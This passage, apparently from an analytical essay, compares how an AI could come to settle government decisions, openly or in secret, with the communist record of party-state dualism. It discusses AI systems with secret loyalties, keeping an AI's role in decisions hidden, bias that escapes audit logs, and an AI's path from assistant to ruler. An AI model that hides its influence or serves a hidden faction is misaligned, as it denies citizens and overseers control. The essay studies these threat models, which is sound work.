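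| | Does the public know that AI settles many decisions? | Can it find out whom the AI serves? | Can it find out which decisions the AI settled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealment | No | No | No |
| Gradual acceptance | Yes | Usually, if it serves anyone | Usually |
| Accepted role, hidden decisions | Yes | Perhaps not | Seldom |

The arguments for hidden rule and for gradual acceptance are compatible. The secret loyalties Forethought describes are dangerous only if governments and armies have already installed AI on a large scale. Nobody could secretly install it in every ministry, so open adoption would have to come first. Gradual acceptance would give a hidden faction its opportunity. It would also remove some of the need to hide, since officials are less suspicious of a system they trust and use every day than of one they have just discovered.

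An AI's part in particular decisions could stay hidden for ordinary reasons. A supplier may claim that its model's instructions are a trade secret, and a security agency may classify them. A minister may want to take credit for good decisions and blame the system only for bad ones. The simplest reason is that nobody publishes the logs. Soviet officials had to write rules, stamp papers and vet couriers to keep the Politburo's part secret, whereas a ministry can obscure an AI's part by having an official sign the letter as usual.

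The hidden part would also be easier to uncover than the Politburo's was, provided somebody had the right to look. A complete log can show the draft, what the official changed and how long she spent on it. The disclosure duty in the Emirates' new decree-law is a partial step towards this. If such rules became common and courts enforced them, it would be hard to keep the AI's decisions hidden while its role was accepted. But a log would not reveal a secret loyalty, because each biased draft might look reasonable by itself. Finding one would require comparing many cases or running a test that changed only the name of the person who stood to gain.

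If citizens openly accepted that AI was deciding their appeals, they might also demand to know why they had lost. But they would need a court or some other body that could make the ministry explain its decisions. Soviet citizens had no such court, and the party made some decisions in secret for about seventy years even though the public knew of its role.

### What the communist record can show

About sixteen states besides the Soviet Union adopted party-state dualism, but as evidence on whether open rule works better than hidden rule, the seventeen are closer to one case than to seventeen independent ones. Most of the others copied the Soviet model, several with the Soviet army present, and their leaders studied the same texts and often trained in Moscow. If all of them proclaimed the party's leading role, this may show that open rule works better, or only that they learned the practice from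 the same source.

Differences among the copies are more informative. For example, comparing the Polish and Soviet constitutional changes of the 1970s can help explain when an open claim to power provokes protest. But these differences cannot show how often a hidden ruler stays hidden, because none of these parties tried to hide that it ruled.

Historians can study the party's secret decisions because the party fell and its archives opened. A group that ruled secretly and was never exposed would not appear in the histories, so the lack of known examples is poor evidence that there were none. This especially weakens the case against concealment.

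A larger difficulty is that the Bolsheviks had already taken power by force when they worked out how to use it. Their experience shows how rulers with an army, a police force and thousands of loyal members arranged their rule behind state institutions. An AI system that wanted power would start with none of these. The hardest step in either argument is explaining how it might get from useful assistant to ruler, and the communist cases offer no example of that.

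The closest communist precedent for gradual acceptance is the unplanned rise of the Politburo and the Secretariat over Sovnarkom by the early 1920s. It supports one part of the argument for acceptance, that decisions can move from one body to another for convenience while the legal position stays the same. But these decisions moved between two groups of Bolsheviks with some members in common, who trusted each other as comrades and could still remove each other from office. It is much less clear that ministers would, for convenience, hand over as many decisions to an AI, which is not one of their own.

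Jedlička treats his examples from the history of technology as aids to thought that need not predict how AI will develop, and the communist cases should be treated the same way. They are most useful where a mechanism depends on something that AI rule would share with party rule. For example, the party had difficulty ruling secretly because many human officials had to act on its decisions. That difficulty is relevant to AI rule as long as many human officials have to act on an AI's decisions, and it becomes less relevant as copies of the system replace them.
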